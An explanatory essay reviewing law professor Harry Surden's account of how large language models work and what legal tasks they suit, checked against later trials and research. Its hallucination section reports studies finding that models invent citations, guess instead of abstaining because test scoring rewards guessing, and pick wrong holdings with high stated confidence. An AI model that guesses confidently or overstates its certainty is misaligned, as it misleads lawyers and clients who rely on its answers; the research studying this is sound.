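# Harry Surden on ChatGPT, Large Language Models and the Law

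## Who is Harry Surden, and how does he explain language models to lawyers?

Harry Surden is a law professor at the University of Colorado who writes about artificial intelligence and what lawyers and judges can do with it. His recent work concerns large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. He came to law from programming. His CV, on the University of Colorado Law School website, lists software jobs at Bloomberg (1995 to 1999) and Cisco (2000 to 2001), a Stanford law degree in 2005, a clerkship with a federal judge in San Francisco, a fellowship at CodeX (Stanford's centre for legal informatics), and the Colorado post from 2008. He became CodeX's associate director in 2023. His law school also credits him, on the faculty page *Harry Surden*, with originating the idea of "computable contracts", agreements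 whose terms a computer can process directly. He published an article of that name in 2012, and later wrote about machine learning in law (2014), self-driving cars (2016, with Mary-Anne Williams) and the values that programmers build into legal software (2022).

Surden explains language models mainly in three texts. *ChatGPT, AI Large Language Models, and Law* gives the longest account of how they work. He prepared this essay for a Fordham symposium in November 2023 and published it in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, published in 2025, is the keynote he gave in April 2024 at a Colorado conference on AI and constitutional law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), he and Andrew Coan, a law professor at the University of Arizona, discuss judges' use of chatbots.

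Surden revised the keynote after delivering it, so its dates are inconsistent. He calls GPT-4 the state of the art "currently, in April 2024", but he demonstrates GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. He also mentions Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, and o1-preview, released in September, though he dates it to October. All of these models are now several generations old.

His latest dated statement on language models appears to be a July 2025 interview, CU Boulder's *How to Embrace AI* (2025). He calls them "absolutely revolutionary" and says he uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini nearly every day, partly to benchmark their legal reasoning. He has stayed active since, and Stanford Law School's *Stanford's FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* includes a photograph of him at the April 2026 CodeX conference. An undated outline, *Improving Reliability in Legal Artificial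 Intelligence*, announces a talk by him on test suites, "harnesses" (the software that surrounds a model and controls what goes in and out) and checking answers with several models. The outline is on the same website as Hack the Law's *LLMxLaw 2026*, so he probably prepared it for that event.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Surden had followed AI for almost twenty years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-3.5 model, in November 2022. He says he was among the researchers it surprised. In the CU Boulder interview, he describes seventeen of his years in the field as somewhat disappointing because AI systems then worked well only in narrow circumstances.

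To show lawyers how the models had changed, Surden put the same questions to new models and to old ones that OpenAI had left online. He wanted questions that a toddler could answer but that nobody was likely to have written down, so he asked how many legs an apple has. "What do apples grow on?" would have been a poor test, because many web pages mention that apples grow on trees and a model can repeat the phrase without understanding what an apple is. The version of GPT-3 available in early 2022 answered that an apple has four legs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both handled the question easily.

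Surden also tested the models on legal work. GPT-3 could not produce a coherent motion for summary judgment, a request that a court decide a case without a trial. In March 2023, GPT-4 drafted one with the right facts, the relevant law and the format a federal district court expects. Surden calls the draft imperfect but quite good. When he asked GPT-3 about the Third Amendment, which covers the quartering of soldiers in private homes, it produced irrelevant and incoherent text.

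Surden was impressed that ChatGPT's replies were relevant to the question, which people who first heard of it through news stories about fake citations may miss. Before late 2022, the hard part was getting a relevant reply, and accuracy was a secondary concern. Surden points to Galactica, a model Meta released a few weeks before ChatGPT, which still failed to give relevant replies outside a narrow area. In the keynote, he estimates that the field made in one year the progress that most researchers had expected to take five to ten.

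The tests are weak evidence. Each consists of one prompt and one reported answer, and these systems vary their answers by design. The tests also cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but fails to use it, a distinction that matters for GPT-3. Surden puts GPT-4 seven months after GPT-3.5 in the essay but four months after it in the keynote. The keynote is about right, since GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023.

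### How a model writes an answer

Surden's explanation begins with the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, including any documents the user pastes or uploads. The prompt goes into the context window, which Surden compares to short-term memory. The window holds everything the model can take into account at once, which is the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. From this text the model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The software then picks one entry and adds it to the context window, and the calculation starts again. Surden speaks of words for simplicity, but he notes that the units are "tokens", often fragments of words, so that "computer" might become "com", "put" and "ter". He gives the size of the vocabulary as 50,000 entries, which fits GPT-2 and GPT-3, but GPT-4 has about twice as many.

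His running example is the question "What is the capital of France?" He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Paris" as the first word of the answer, 0.30 to "The", and scatters the remaining 0.10 over tens of thousands of other entries, with a minute share for "tree". If the software always took the top candidate, every answer would begin with "Paris". Instead it draws with some randomness, and about three answers in ten begin with "The". The context window now contains the question followed by "The", and the model calculates afresh. "Capital" might get 0.90, then "of" 0.98, "France" 0.99, "is" 0.98 and "Paris" 0.97. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the steps:

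0.30 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.25

Each factor is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of a word given all the text before it. In another of Surden's examples, a model is writing a poem about a dog. A word like "loudly" becomes likely after "A dog barks", while "fetch" becomes likely after "A dog plays". Because each word depends on the text before it, one unlucky draw near the start can change the rest of an answer.

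Surden concludes from this that models can only look backward. He writes that they cannot see the later parts of an answer and "do not know what sentences they will ultimately produce", though he expected this limitation to shrink in later systems. He is right that the input doesn't include the later words, since they do not exist yet, but his claim is too strong as a description of what happens inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had produced any of the second line, the researchers found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit", two candidates for the rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they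 inserted "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

So the model had already selected the rhyming word and chose the words before it to lead there. The evidence is persuasive because interfering with the model's activity changed the line, which would not have happened if that activity had merely accompanied the writing. How far the finding extends is less clear. A rhyme tightly constrains one word a few steps ahead, so the finding doesn't show that a model starting a ten-page brief has already fixed the conclusion. Surden's practical advice to have the model set out the relevant facts before it answers holds either way, because the model can use those facts once they are in the context window.

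### Where the probabilities come from

A language model contains billions or trillions of numbers called parameters. Before training, they are random, and the model is as likely to continue "The capital of France is" with "tree" as with "Paris". Surden describes pretraining as a guessing game played over a large part of the internet and many books. The software hides the next word of a document, the model predicts it from the preceding words, and the software then reveals the actual word. If the model favoured "tree", a mathematical procedure identifies the parameters that contributed to that prediction and weakens their influence, and it strengthens the influence of those that would have favoured "Paris". The process then repeats with the next word.

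He contrasts this with training a spam filter, which requires people to label messages as spam. Such labeling is slow and, for other kinds of text, expensive. In ordinary prose, the next word is already the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Computer scientists call this self-supervised learning, and without it nobody could have trained on text at this scale. Even so, Surden estimated in early 2024 that pretraining a leading model took months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

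Surden describes the model as adjusting its parameters whenever it guesses wrong, but training also adjusts them when the top guess is right. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word. If all 50,000 entries are equally likely, the error on "Paris" is about 10.8. At the invented probability of 0.60, it is about 0.5, which is still above zero, so training continues to adjust the parameters. The model learns a probability for each entry, which fits Surden's observation that "Paris" and "The" are both good ways to begin.

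The calculation requires words to be represented as numbers. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with related meanings have similar lists. Surden's examples are "Paris" and "France", and "dog" and "bark". In his view, software stopped treating words as strings of letters when it began using word vectors. But one list per word is not enough, because many words have several meanings. His example is a user who writes "I am looking for a new phone" and then asks about apples.

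Models handle this with self-attention, a mechanism that weighs the words in the context window against one another. It is the core of the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and the T in GPT. For each word, the model calculates how relevant every earlier word is, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to blend the words' vectors. In an invented example, each vector has only two numbers, one for fruit and one for electronics. "Apples" starts at (0.6, 0.4) and "phone" at (0, 1). If the two get equal weight, "apples" moves to (0.3, 0.7), and words like "Android" become more likely to come next than "peel". Real vectors have thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning, and the model repeats the blending through many layers.

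Surden says this design let models connect words that were far apart, which earlier systems could not do beyond a few sentences. He says it also let them process long stretches of training text in parallel, which made training on billions of pages feasible.

Self-attention also makes long documents expensive, and here Surden gets the arithmetic badly wrong. To extend the context window from 8,000 to 9,000 words, he writes, takes "approximately a million times (1,000 x 1,000) more computation". If every word is compared with every word, the number of comparisons is the square of the length. That gives 64 million comparisons at 8,000 words and 81 million at 9,000, an increase of about 27%. The extra 17 million break down as follows:

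9,000² − 8,000² = (2 × 8,000 × 1,000) + 1,000² = 16 million + 1 million

Surden's million is the last term, which counts the comparisons of the new words with one another. He mistook this number of additional comparisons for a multiplier and left out the much larger number of comparisons between new and old words. GPT models compare each word only with those before it, which halves both totals and leaves the percentage increase almost unchanged. Other parts of the calculation grow in proportion to length, so the overall increase is between 12.5% and 27%. Surden also gets the page count wrong in the same passage. He says 1,000 words is ten pages, but it is about four at the rate he uses elsewhere in the essay.

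The error matters because a lawyer who believed it would conclude that language models could never handle long documents. Surden himself did not draw that conclusion. He reported that Google already had an experimental model with a context window of a million words, and he expected others to follow. His broader point, that the computation required grows faster than the length of the text, is correct for standard self-attention.

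### From text generator to assistant

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Surden attributes the change from GPT-3 to ChatGPT mainly to two further rounds of training. In the first, instruction tuning, OpenAI trained the model on thousands of questions and instructions paired with good answers that contractors had written. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produced several answers to the same prompt, people picked the best and the worst, and OpenAI trained a separate system, the reward model, to imitate their ratings. The reward model then scored answers automatically, and OpenAI used those scores to push the language model towards answers that people were likely to prefer.

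Surden gives OpenAI slightly too much credit for instruction tuning, since his own footnote shows that Google researchers had published on it in 2021. He also writes of hundreds of contractors, but the paper he cites, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, mentions about 40.

In that paper, Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning on this scale adds little knowledge, and Surden describes it as drawing out abilities already latent in the model. If so, GPT-3's four-legged apple is weak evidence that the model lacked common sense. GPT-3 may have given that answer only because OpenAI had not yet trained it to answer questions truthfully. Some of the improvement Surden saw was probably in usability,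 though better usability doesn't easily explain the quality of GPT-4's legal drafting.

### "Understanding" and reasoning

Surden puts "understand" in quotation marks when he first applies it to a model, and explains why in a footnote. Models arrive at their results "through statistical approximations", he writes, and quite likely do not understand language in a way comparable to people. He uses the word functionally, to mean that the output responds to the input and often resembles what a person who understood it would have written. In the CU Boulder interview he drops the hedge, calling models "still simulation machines" that do not think, are not conscious, and reproduce variants of patterns from their training data.

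The functional definition serves lawyers well because they can check outputs but not minds. The argument behind the quotation marks is weaker. Statistical training explains how a model's parameters got their values, but not what calculation they now carry out. For example, few people would have guessed from the phrase "next-word prediction" that a model picks its rhyme before it begins the line. Surden may well be right that models do not understand in the human sense, but describing how they were trained will not settle the question.

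Surden writes that OpenAI had built GPT-3.5 to produce human-like text, and that its ability to solve problems "emerged spontaneously" as a by-product of training on enormous amounts of data, including program code, mathematics and logic puzzles. In the keynote he calls this completely unexpected.

"Emergent" has a narrower meaning in the research literature. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used it for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 80% of the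 time, independently, scores 11%. At 90% it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill looks like a leap in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, many of the leaps flattened into smooth curves. However, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities still appear abruptly under smoother measures, once a model's prediction error falls below a certain level.

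This dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly, so the criticism barely affects Surden's main claim, which is that nobody planned for reasoning. It does weaken his picture of abilities that appear all at once as systems grow. His comparison of GPT-3 with its successors cannot support that picture, because the models differ in tuning as well as size. But all-or-nothing scoring often suits legal work. A citation with nine correct elements out of ten is still wrong, and a model that goes from mostly wrong to mostly right has changed abruptly for the person relying on it.

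Reasoning may have been a by-product of training in GPT-3.5, but developers now train models specifically to reason. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. It gave a pretrained model mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check, and rewarded correct attempts, without providing any human-written solutions to copy. During training, the model's accuracy on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

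Surden mentions o1-preview near the end of the printed keynote, as a model that spends time planning and verifying before it answers, but he leaves his earlier explanation of reasoning unchanged. His account of training therefore omits the last stage, in which a model learns partly from its own attempts, including solutions that no person wrote down. This stage also makes it harder to defend his 2025 description of models as reproducing variants of what they have already seen.

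## What legal work does Surden think the models can do?

Surden's advice on legal work follows from his account of the context window. He thinks a model does best when the prompt contains the text it needs, and worst when it has to rely on what its parameters retain from training, which he compares to a compressed database. So he ranks summarising a document and answering questions about it first, followed by drafting short documents from examples and then basic legal analysis, though he never directly compares the last two.

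### From summaries to legal analysis

For the top task, a lawyer pastes a motion, opinion or statute into the prompt and asks about it. Surden describes this as talking to one's documents, because the lawyer can ask for a clearer explanation, an example or a counterexample. In 2024 he recommended pasting the text rather than uploading a PDF, for technical reasons he didn't explain. If the document doesn't fit in the context window, the model may refuse the task or give an unreliable answer based on part of the text. Even a good answer covers only what the lawyer supplied, so a model can explain the plain meaning of a statute, but the lawyer has to find out how courts have interpreted it.

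For drafting, the lawyer gives the model earlier documents of the same kind to imitate. Surden finds this more reliable for documents of a few pages than for long, complex ones. For legal analysis, he wants the lawyer to include the relevant law and the facts in the prompt. He calls GPT-4 "quite reliable" for basic problems when the prompt has both. He warns in his essay that models handle abstract questions much worse than summaries, and in the keynote he advises against relying on them to interpret the Constitution.

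The order also roughly matches how easily a lawyer can check the result. Anyone can compare a statement in a summary with the page it came from, but the conclusion of a legal analysis isn't in the prompt. Surden doesn't discuss omissions, which are harder to catch in a summary. If a model leaves out an important exception, a lawyer will notice only by reading the document, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

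### Three demonstrations

Surden supports this advice with three demonstrations in the keynote. He asked GPT-4o for a merger agreement between two fictional companies and got something close to a junior attorney's rough first draft. He gave GPT-4 a slip-and-fall case he had made up, and it estimated the plaintiff's chance of winning at about 30%, in line with his own prediction. He thought its analysis was at least as good as what most of his torts students would produce. He also asked GPT-4 whether a homeowner's insurance policy covered various hypothetical losses, and it did a reasonably good job, citing the actual provisions.

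One success proves that a model can do a task, which was news in 2023, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the model fails. Speakers don't choose their examples at random, but even if the three demonstrations were a random sample of GPT-4's legal work, a model that failed 63% of the time would still pass all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence, Surden would need 59 successes in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

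The 30% estimate is harder to assess because an invented case has no outcome. Testing such estimates takes many real cases. If a model gives a hundred plaintiffs a 30% chance each, about thirty should win. Surden, who wrote the facts, agreed with the number, but that shows only that the model's estimate matched his own. The insurance example is more useful because anyone can compare the cited provisions with the policy.

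There is also some evidence against his comparison with torts students. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave law students exams with and without GPT-4. Using GPT-4 raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, which are closer to Surden's torts problem. If GPT-4 wrote better essays than most students, it should have raised most students' essay scores, unless they used it badly.

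### The brief and the intern

In *Who Can Write a Better Brief* (Colorado Lawyer, 2023), Ronald Sandgrund, a Colorado lawyer and columnist, asked Surden about court filings. He also interviewed the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. Despite the title, nobody compared any briefs. Surden said that GPT-3.5 was not good enough for this work and that GPT-4 could write a good first draft of a motion, but that a lawyer should not file that draft unchanged. For simple cases, he thought the models would soon produce drafts that a lawyer could file after a lot of checking and further analysis. For complicated cases, he called them "first-draft machines".

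Sandgrund then asked whether lawyers who must vouch for a brief would have to redo all the work the software had saved them. Surden said it was too early to tell and called for independent tests comparing the models with attorneys. A model saves time only if checking and correcting its draft takes less time than writing one. It probably does for a routine contract, but that is much less obvious for a brief in which the lawyer has to read every cited case.

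Surden explains supervision most fully by comparing the models to junior colleagues. In the interview he told lawyers to check a model's work as they would a junior associate's. In the essay he likened GPT-4 to a "diligent yet inexperienced" third-year law student intern. By the keynote the intern was at the top of the class, but his advice had barely changed. A lawyer would check an intern's draft, rewrite much of it and add the experience the intern lacks before sending it to a judge or client.

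Comparing a model to an intern makes clear that the lawyer is responsible for the result, but it is a poor guide to where the errors will be. An intern who is out of their depth usually writes a weak memo, whereas a model can write a polished memo that relies on a nonexistent case. Lawyers therefore should not check a model's memo less carefully because it is well written.

Surden's reliance on supervision is also hard to reconcile with one of his reasons for studying AI, because the people he hoped it would help have no lawyer to check the draft. He told Sandgrund that, by some accounts, 80% of Americans who need legal help cannot get or afford it, and he hoped technology could narrow the gap.

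### Client information

Many of these tasks require a lawyer to give the model information about a client. A merger agreement, for example, needs the background to the deal. Surden warns that AI companies do not promise to keep prompts from free and lower-tier accounts, including the paid "Plus" tier, out of future training. In the essay he adds that human reviewers may read them. He is more comfortable with enterprise accounts, which have contractual protections, but for sensitive work he generally prefers specialised legal tools such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw CoCounsel. He thinks the chance of a client's secret leaking through training is probably low. He also sees a small but probably real risk of losing attorney-client privilege.

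Surden treats confidentiality and privilege more or less together, but they are different protections. Confidentiality is a professional duty that covers nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, while privilege is a rule of evidence that protects certain communications from compelled disclosure. Switching off training removes one threat to confidentiality but doesn't settle whether a court would treat the prompts as privileged, because the company may still store them. But lawyers already keep client files with cloud providers, so storage by a vendor doesn't automatically waive privilege.

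The American Bar Association went further than Surden, who does not mention a need for client consent. In its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, it advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and said that a standard clause in an engagement letter was not enough.

Providers' terms have also changed. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer accounts, including paid ones, whether it could train on their chats. The change did not apply to business accounts. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who trains lawyers, warns that the consumer version of Google's Gemini has one of the worst training opt-outs among the major American developers. Surden's distinction between consumer and enterprise accounts therefore still works as a first test, but paying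 for an account doesn't guarantee that it is safe. He also cites SOC 2, an audit standard for security controls, as a sign of enterprise protection. Such an audit doesn't by itself forbid training, so the lawyer still has to read the contract.

### What the trials found

Researchers had begun the testing Surden had asked for by the time his essay appeared, and he cited their work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made the students much faster, but it improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most. These results support Surden's description of GPT-4 as a drafting aid more than his praise for its analysis.

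Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a specialised tool that retrieves legal sources. The study involved 127 students from two law schools, according to LawSites in *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Each student did six assignments, two with each tool and two without AI, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). Graders scored the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

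Quality rose on four of the six assignments, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five. The tools did especially well on complex work such as writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints. OpenAI and Vincent's owner gave the students free access but did not fund the research.

These results fit Surden's ranking only loosely. Analysing a complaint means asking questions about a supplied document, which he ranks first, but writing a persuasive letter takes judgement as well as an example to copy. The trial also measured how much the tools helped, whereas Surden was ranking reliability. A tool might summarise a document almost perfectly and still help students little, because they can summarise well on their own.

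A trial at the University of Minnesota comes closer to testing the ranking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, posted in April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz gave about 100 upper-level students a problem about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay with an object when it changes hands. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo on the legal rule from five supplied sources. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this memo and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a short closed-book test and spent up to an hour on a second memo applying the rule to a client's facts, both without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

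On the first memo, the students with Gemini finished sooner and did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. This strongly supports Surden's view that models work well on supplied material. The researchers had expected those students to understand the law less well afterwards, but found that they understood it just as well. The same students then wrote better client memos without AI. Minnesota Law suggests that using AI early had strengthened their independent reasoning. A simpler explanation is that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used Gemini had better notes.

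In the final revision, weak memos often improved, while some of the stronger ones got worse. Some of this would probably have happened without AI, since a student who scores unusually well on one task tends to score closer to the average on the next. Everyone used Gemini at this stage, so there was no comparison group revising without it. Still, the trial gives some support to the order of work in Surden's intern comparison, in which the model drafts and the lawyer revises, and less to having a lawyer write a good memo and then ask a model to polish it in a hurry.

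### Does the intern comparison still fit?

The evidence that fits the intern comparison least well comes from a blind test of law professors. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contracts professors wrote answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours. They then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers won 75.92% of their comparisons with professors' answers. Answers from NotebookLM, a Google tool that the researchers had given the course casebook, won 74.75%. The judges flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers.

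Gemini won 77.17% of comparisons on questions about cases and the commercial code and 74.24% on hypotheticals, a smaller drop from recalling cases to applying law to new facts than Surden's ranking would suggest. NotebookLM had the casebook, but even on questions the casebook answered, it won only 42.07% of its contests with Gemini. Contract law is a standard subject, though, and a model has probably seen a great deal of it in training. Supplied sources may matter much more for an obscure local rule.

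The professors chose the answer they preferred, which may not have been the correct one. Longer answers tended to win, although the researchers found that length and other features of style explained only part of the models' advantage. Short answers about contract law also leave out much of legal practice, such as finding the facts or managing a case over months. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, cautions in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the study measured the quality of answers and left open how best to use the tools in teaching.

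Even so, "inexperienced intern" is now a misleading description of the quality of such answers. The researchers later checked another model's choices against the professors' and then used it as a judge. It ranked newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.7 higher still. The gap between tasks does not seem to have closed everywhere. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Neelamegam and Nirmala, who reported that models summarised and classified legal texts well but struggled with structured legal reasoning.

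The comparison with an intern still holds only in that a lawyer must check the model's work, and checking gets harder as the work improves. A supervisor can usually spot an intern's mistakes because the supervisor knows more law. That advantage shrinks when the model's answer is better than the one the supervisor would have written, so the lawyer has to rely more on reading the sources.

### Predicting what comes next

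Surden ends the keynote by asking his audience to distrust detailed predictions about AI more than two or three years ahead, including his own. He argues that technology and society are too complex for anyone to foresee the details, and that the details matter most. Forecasters who turn out to be right may have been lucky, because if a thousand people each make a prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right. Surden trusts only modest projections of known trends over a year or two. He is less cautious in his essay, where he tries to identify limitations likely to last five years.

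Surden doesn't quite follow his own advice. He suggests that GPT-5 might have ten trillion parameters, and says that GPT-4, at an estimated one trillion, was about ten times the size of GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so that estimate would make GPT-4 less than six times its size. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

His general expectations have held up well. In 2024, he said most models could reliably handle 50 to 100 pages, and he expected context windows to grow. A window of one million tokens, which was experimental then, holds about 750,000 words, or some 3,000 pages at his usual 250 words a page. That is enough for a legal treatise, as he had hoped, though the model may not use every page equally well. He also expected more agents, systems that plan and carry out the steps towards a goal. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled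 person a day or more.

His prediction of built-in checking is harder to judge. Models that reason before they answer are now common, as he expected. But Schwarcz and colleagues tested o1-preview, the model he had used as his example, and credited it with deeper analysis. They credited Vincent AI, which uses legal sources, rather than o1-preview with avoiding extra hallucinations.

Most of these forecasts were safe because Surden predicted the direction of change but not the amount. His method would have failed to predict ChatGPT, because the known trends of early 2022 pointed to slow progress in language processing.

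## Why do models invent cases, and how well do Surden's remedies work?

A hallucination is a false statement that sounds plausible, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. In Surden's account, a model produces hallucinations the same way it produces correct answers, by predicting each word from the preceding text. If the prompt contains nothing relevant, the model has to rely on information stored in its parameters during training.

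### How a model invents a citation

Surden's example is the question "What are the factors of fair use in copyright?" Fair use is the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The question is a fairly easy test because the four factors are in the Copyright Act and many web pages repeat them. A request for a case is harder, such as when a lawyer supplies no text and asks for a decision holding that a company's photocopying of journal articles for its researchers was not fair use.

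Much of the answer is easy to predict. A case name has two parties with "v." between them, and a publisher is a likely plaintiff. The citation then lists a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page number and a year. Millions of citations follow this format, so the model gives the right kind of word a high probability at each step. The exact numbers can be harder to predict. If the training text cites a landmark case thousands of times, one volume number may get nearly all the probability. For a case that the text rarely mentions, the model might spread the probability over 300 volumes. The software still picks one, and if all 300 are equally likely, it has a 1 in 300 chance of being right. It then has to guess the page number too, and a reader can't tell from the finished citation which parts were guesses.

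Now suppose the lawyer pastes in a treatise passage on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, 60 F.3d 913 (2d Cir. 1994), in which a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defence for this kind of copying. The citation is now in the context window, so the model can copy it instead of assembling one. Once the model has written "Texaco", self-attention lets it draw heavily on the words that follow that name in the passage, which makes "60" by far the most likely next number. The model may still misuse the case. The court limited its ruling to systematic copying by an institution, but a model could cite *Texaco* against a professor who copied a single article.

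### Why models guess

Surden's explanation doesn't fully explain why a model produces a made-up case name instead of "I don't know", which is also a sequence of words it could predict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute invented answers to both how models are trained and how they are tested.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about training concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthdays the text never gave, according to a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess among 365 dates is almost always wrong. They prove that a pretrained model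 will get at least roughly that share wrong, provided its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, which is what pretraining aims for.

Little about a case predicts its volume and page numbers, just as little about a person predicts their birthday. Courts cite a few cases constantly and most cases rarely, so a model should be most likely to invent details when a case is obscure. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, treats it as well established that models are more likely to make things up about subjects that are rarer in their training text. Obscure cases are also the ones lawyers most need help finding.

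The second part of the argument is about scoring. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs nine points, the same guess is worth

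0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6

and guessing pays only when the model is more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues add two things to Surden's account. They predict which facts a model will invent, and they attribute part of the problem to developers' choices rather than to predicting one word at a time. Their proof doesn't depend on word-by-word prediction. They put a little too much of the blame on public tests, though. Three of the four work at OpenAI, and a developer can reward abstention in its own training without waiting for leaderboards to change.

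Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found the same habit in law. Demir took passages from court opinions that cite a case, removed the description of its holding, and asked models to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these", which was also on the list. Six general language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. All six were cheaper models running with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models may do better. In a pilot, one of the six gave an average confidence of 91% for its wrong picks, which suggests that asking a model how sure it is offers little protection.

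### Giving the model something to read

Surden's main remedy is prompt augmentation, his term for adding relevant, reliable text to the prompt. He says it makes an accurate answer "vastly more likely", by the same mechanism as in the *Texaco* example. But in that example the lawyer already had a passage that named the case. Pasting text helps a lawyer use an authority much more than it helps the lawyer find one. People without access to a treatise or legal database also benefit least.

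Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates the search. Software searches a database for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Surden expects the same benefit because the text ends up in the same context window. But software now chooses the text, often by similarity of wording, and legal terms that look alike can mean different things. If the search finds nothing useful, a model trained to guess may still guess, which is why Kalai and colleagues say that search is no panacea.

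Surden's advice to have the model list the relevant facts and then solve the problem step by step also works through the context window. Kalai and colleagues give an example where working in steps clearly helps. DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

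But the letters were in the prompt, whereas if the model has not retained a case's page number, reasoning will not recover it. And if the list of facts includes an invented case, the rest of the answer will build on it. The technique should therefore improve legal analysis much more than it improves citations. Many newer models also reason in steps without being asked, so users have less need to request it than they did in 2024.

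### Testing the specialised tools

Surden prefers specialised legal tools, which combine a language model with a legal database, but in his 2024 essay he warned that they "struggle with similar accuracy issues" and called for rigorous checking. Vendors made bolder claims, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers asked three commercial tools these questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted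 an answer as a hallucination if it said something false or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused the question or gave no proper citation.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, which supports Surden's case for supplying models with text. Ask Practical Law AI looks safer than it was because it often gave no complete answer. Of its 37 complete answers, 17 contained a hallucination.

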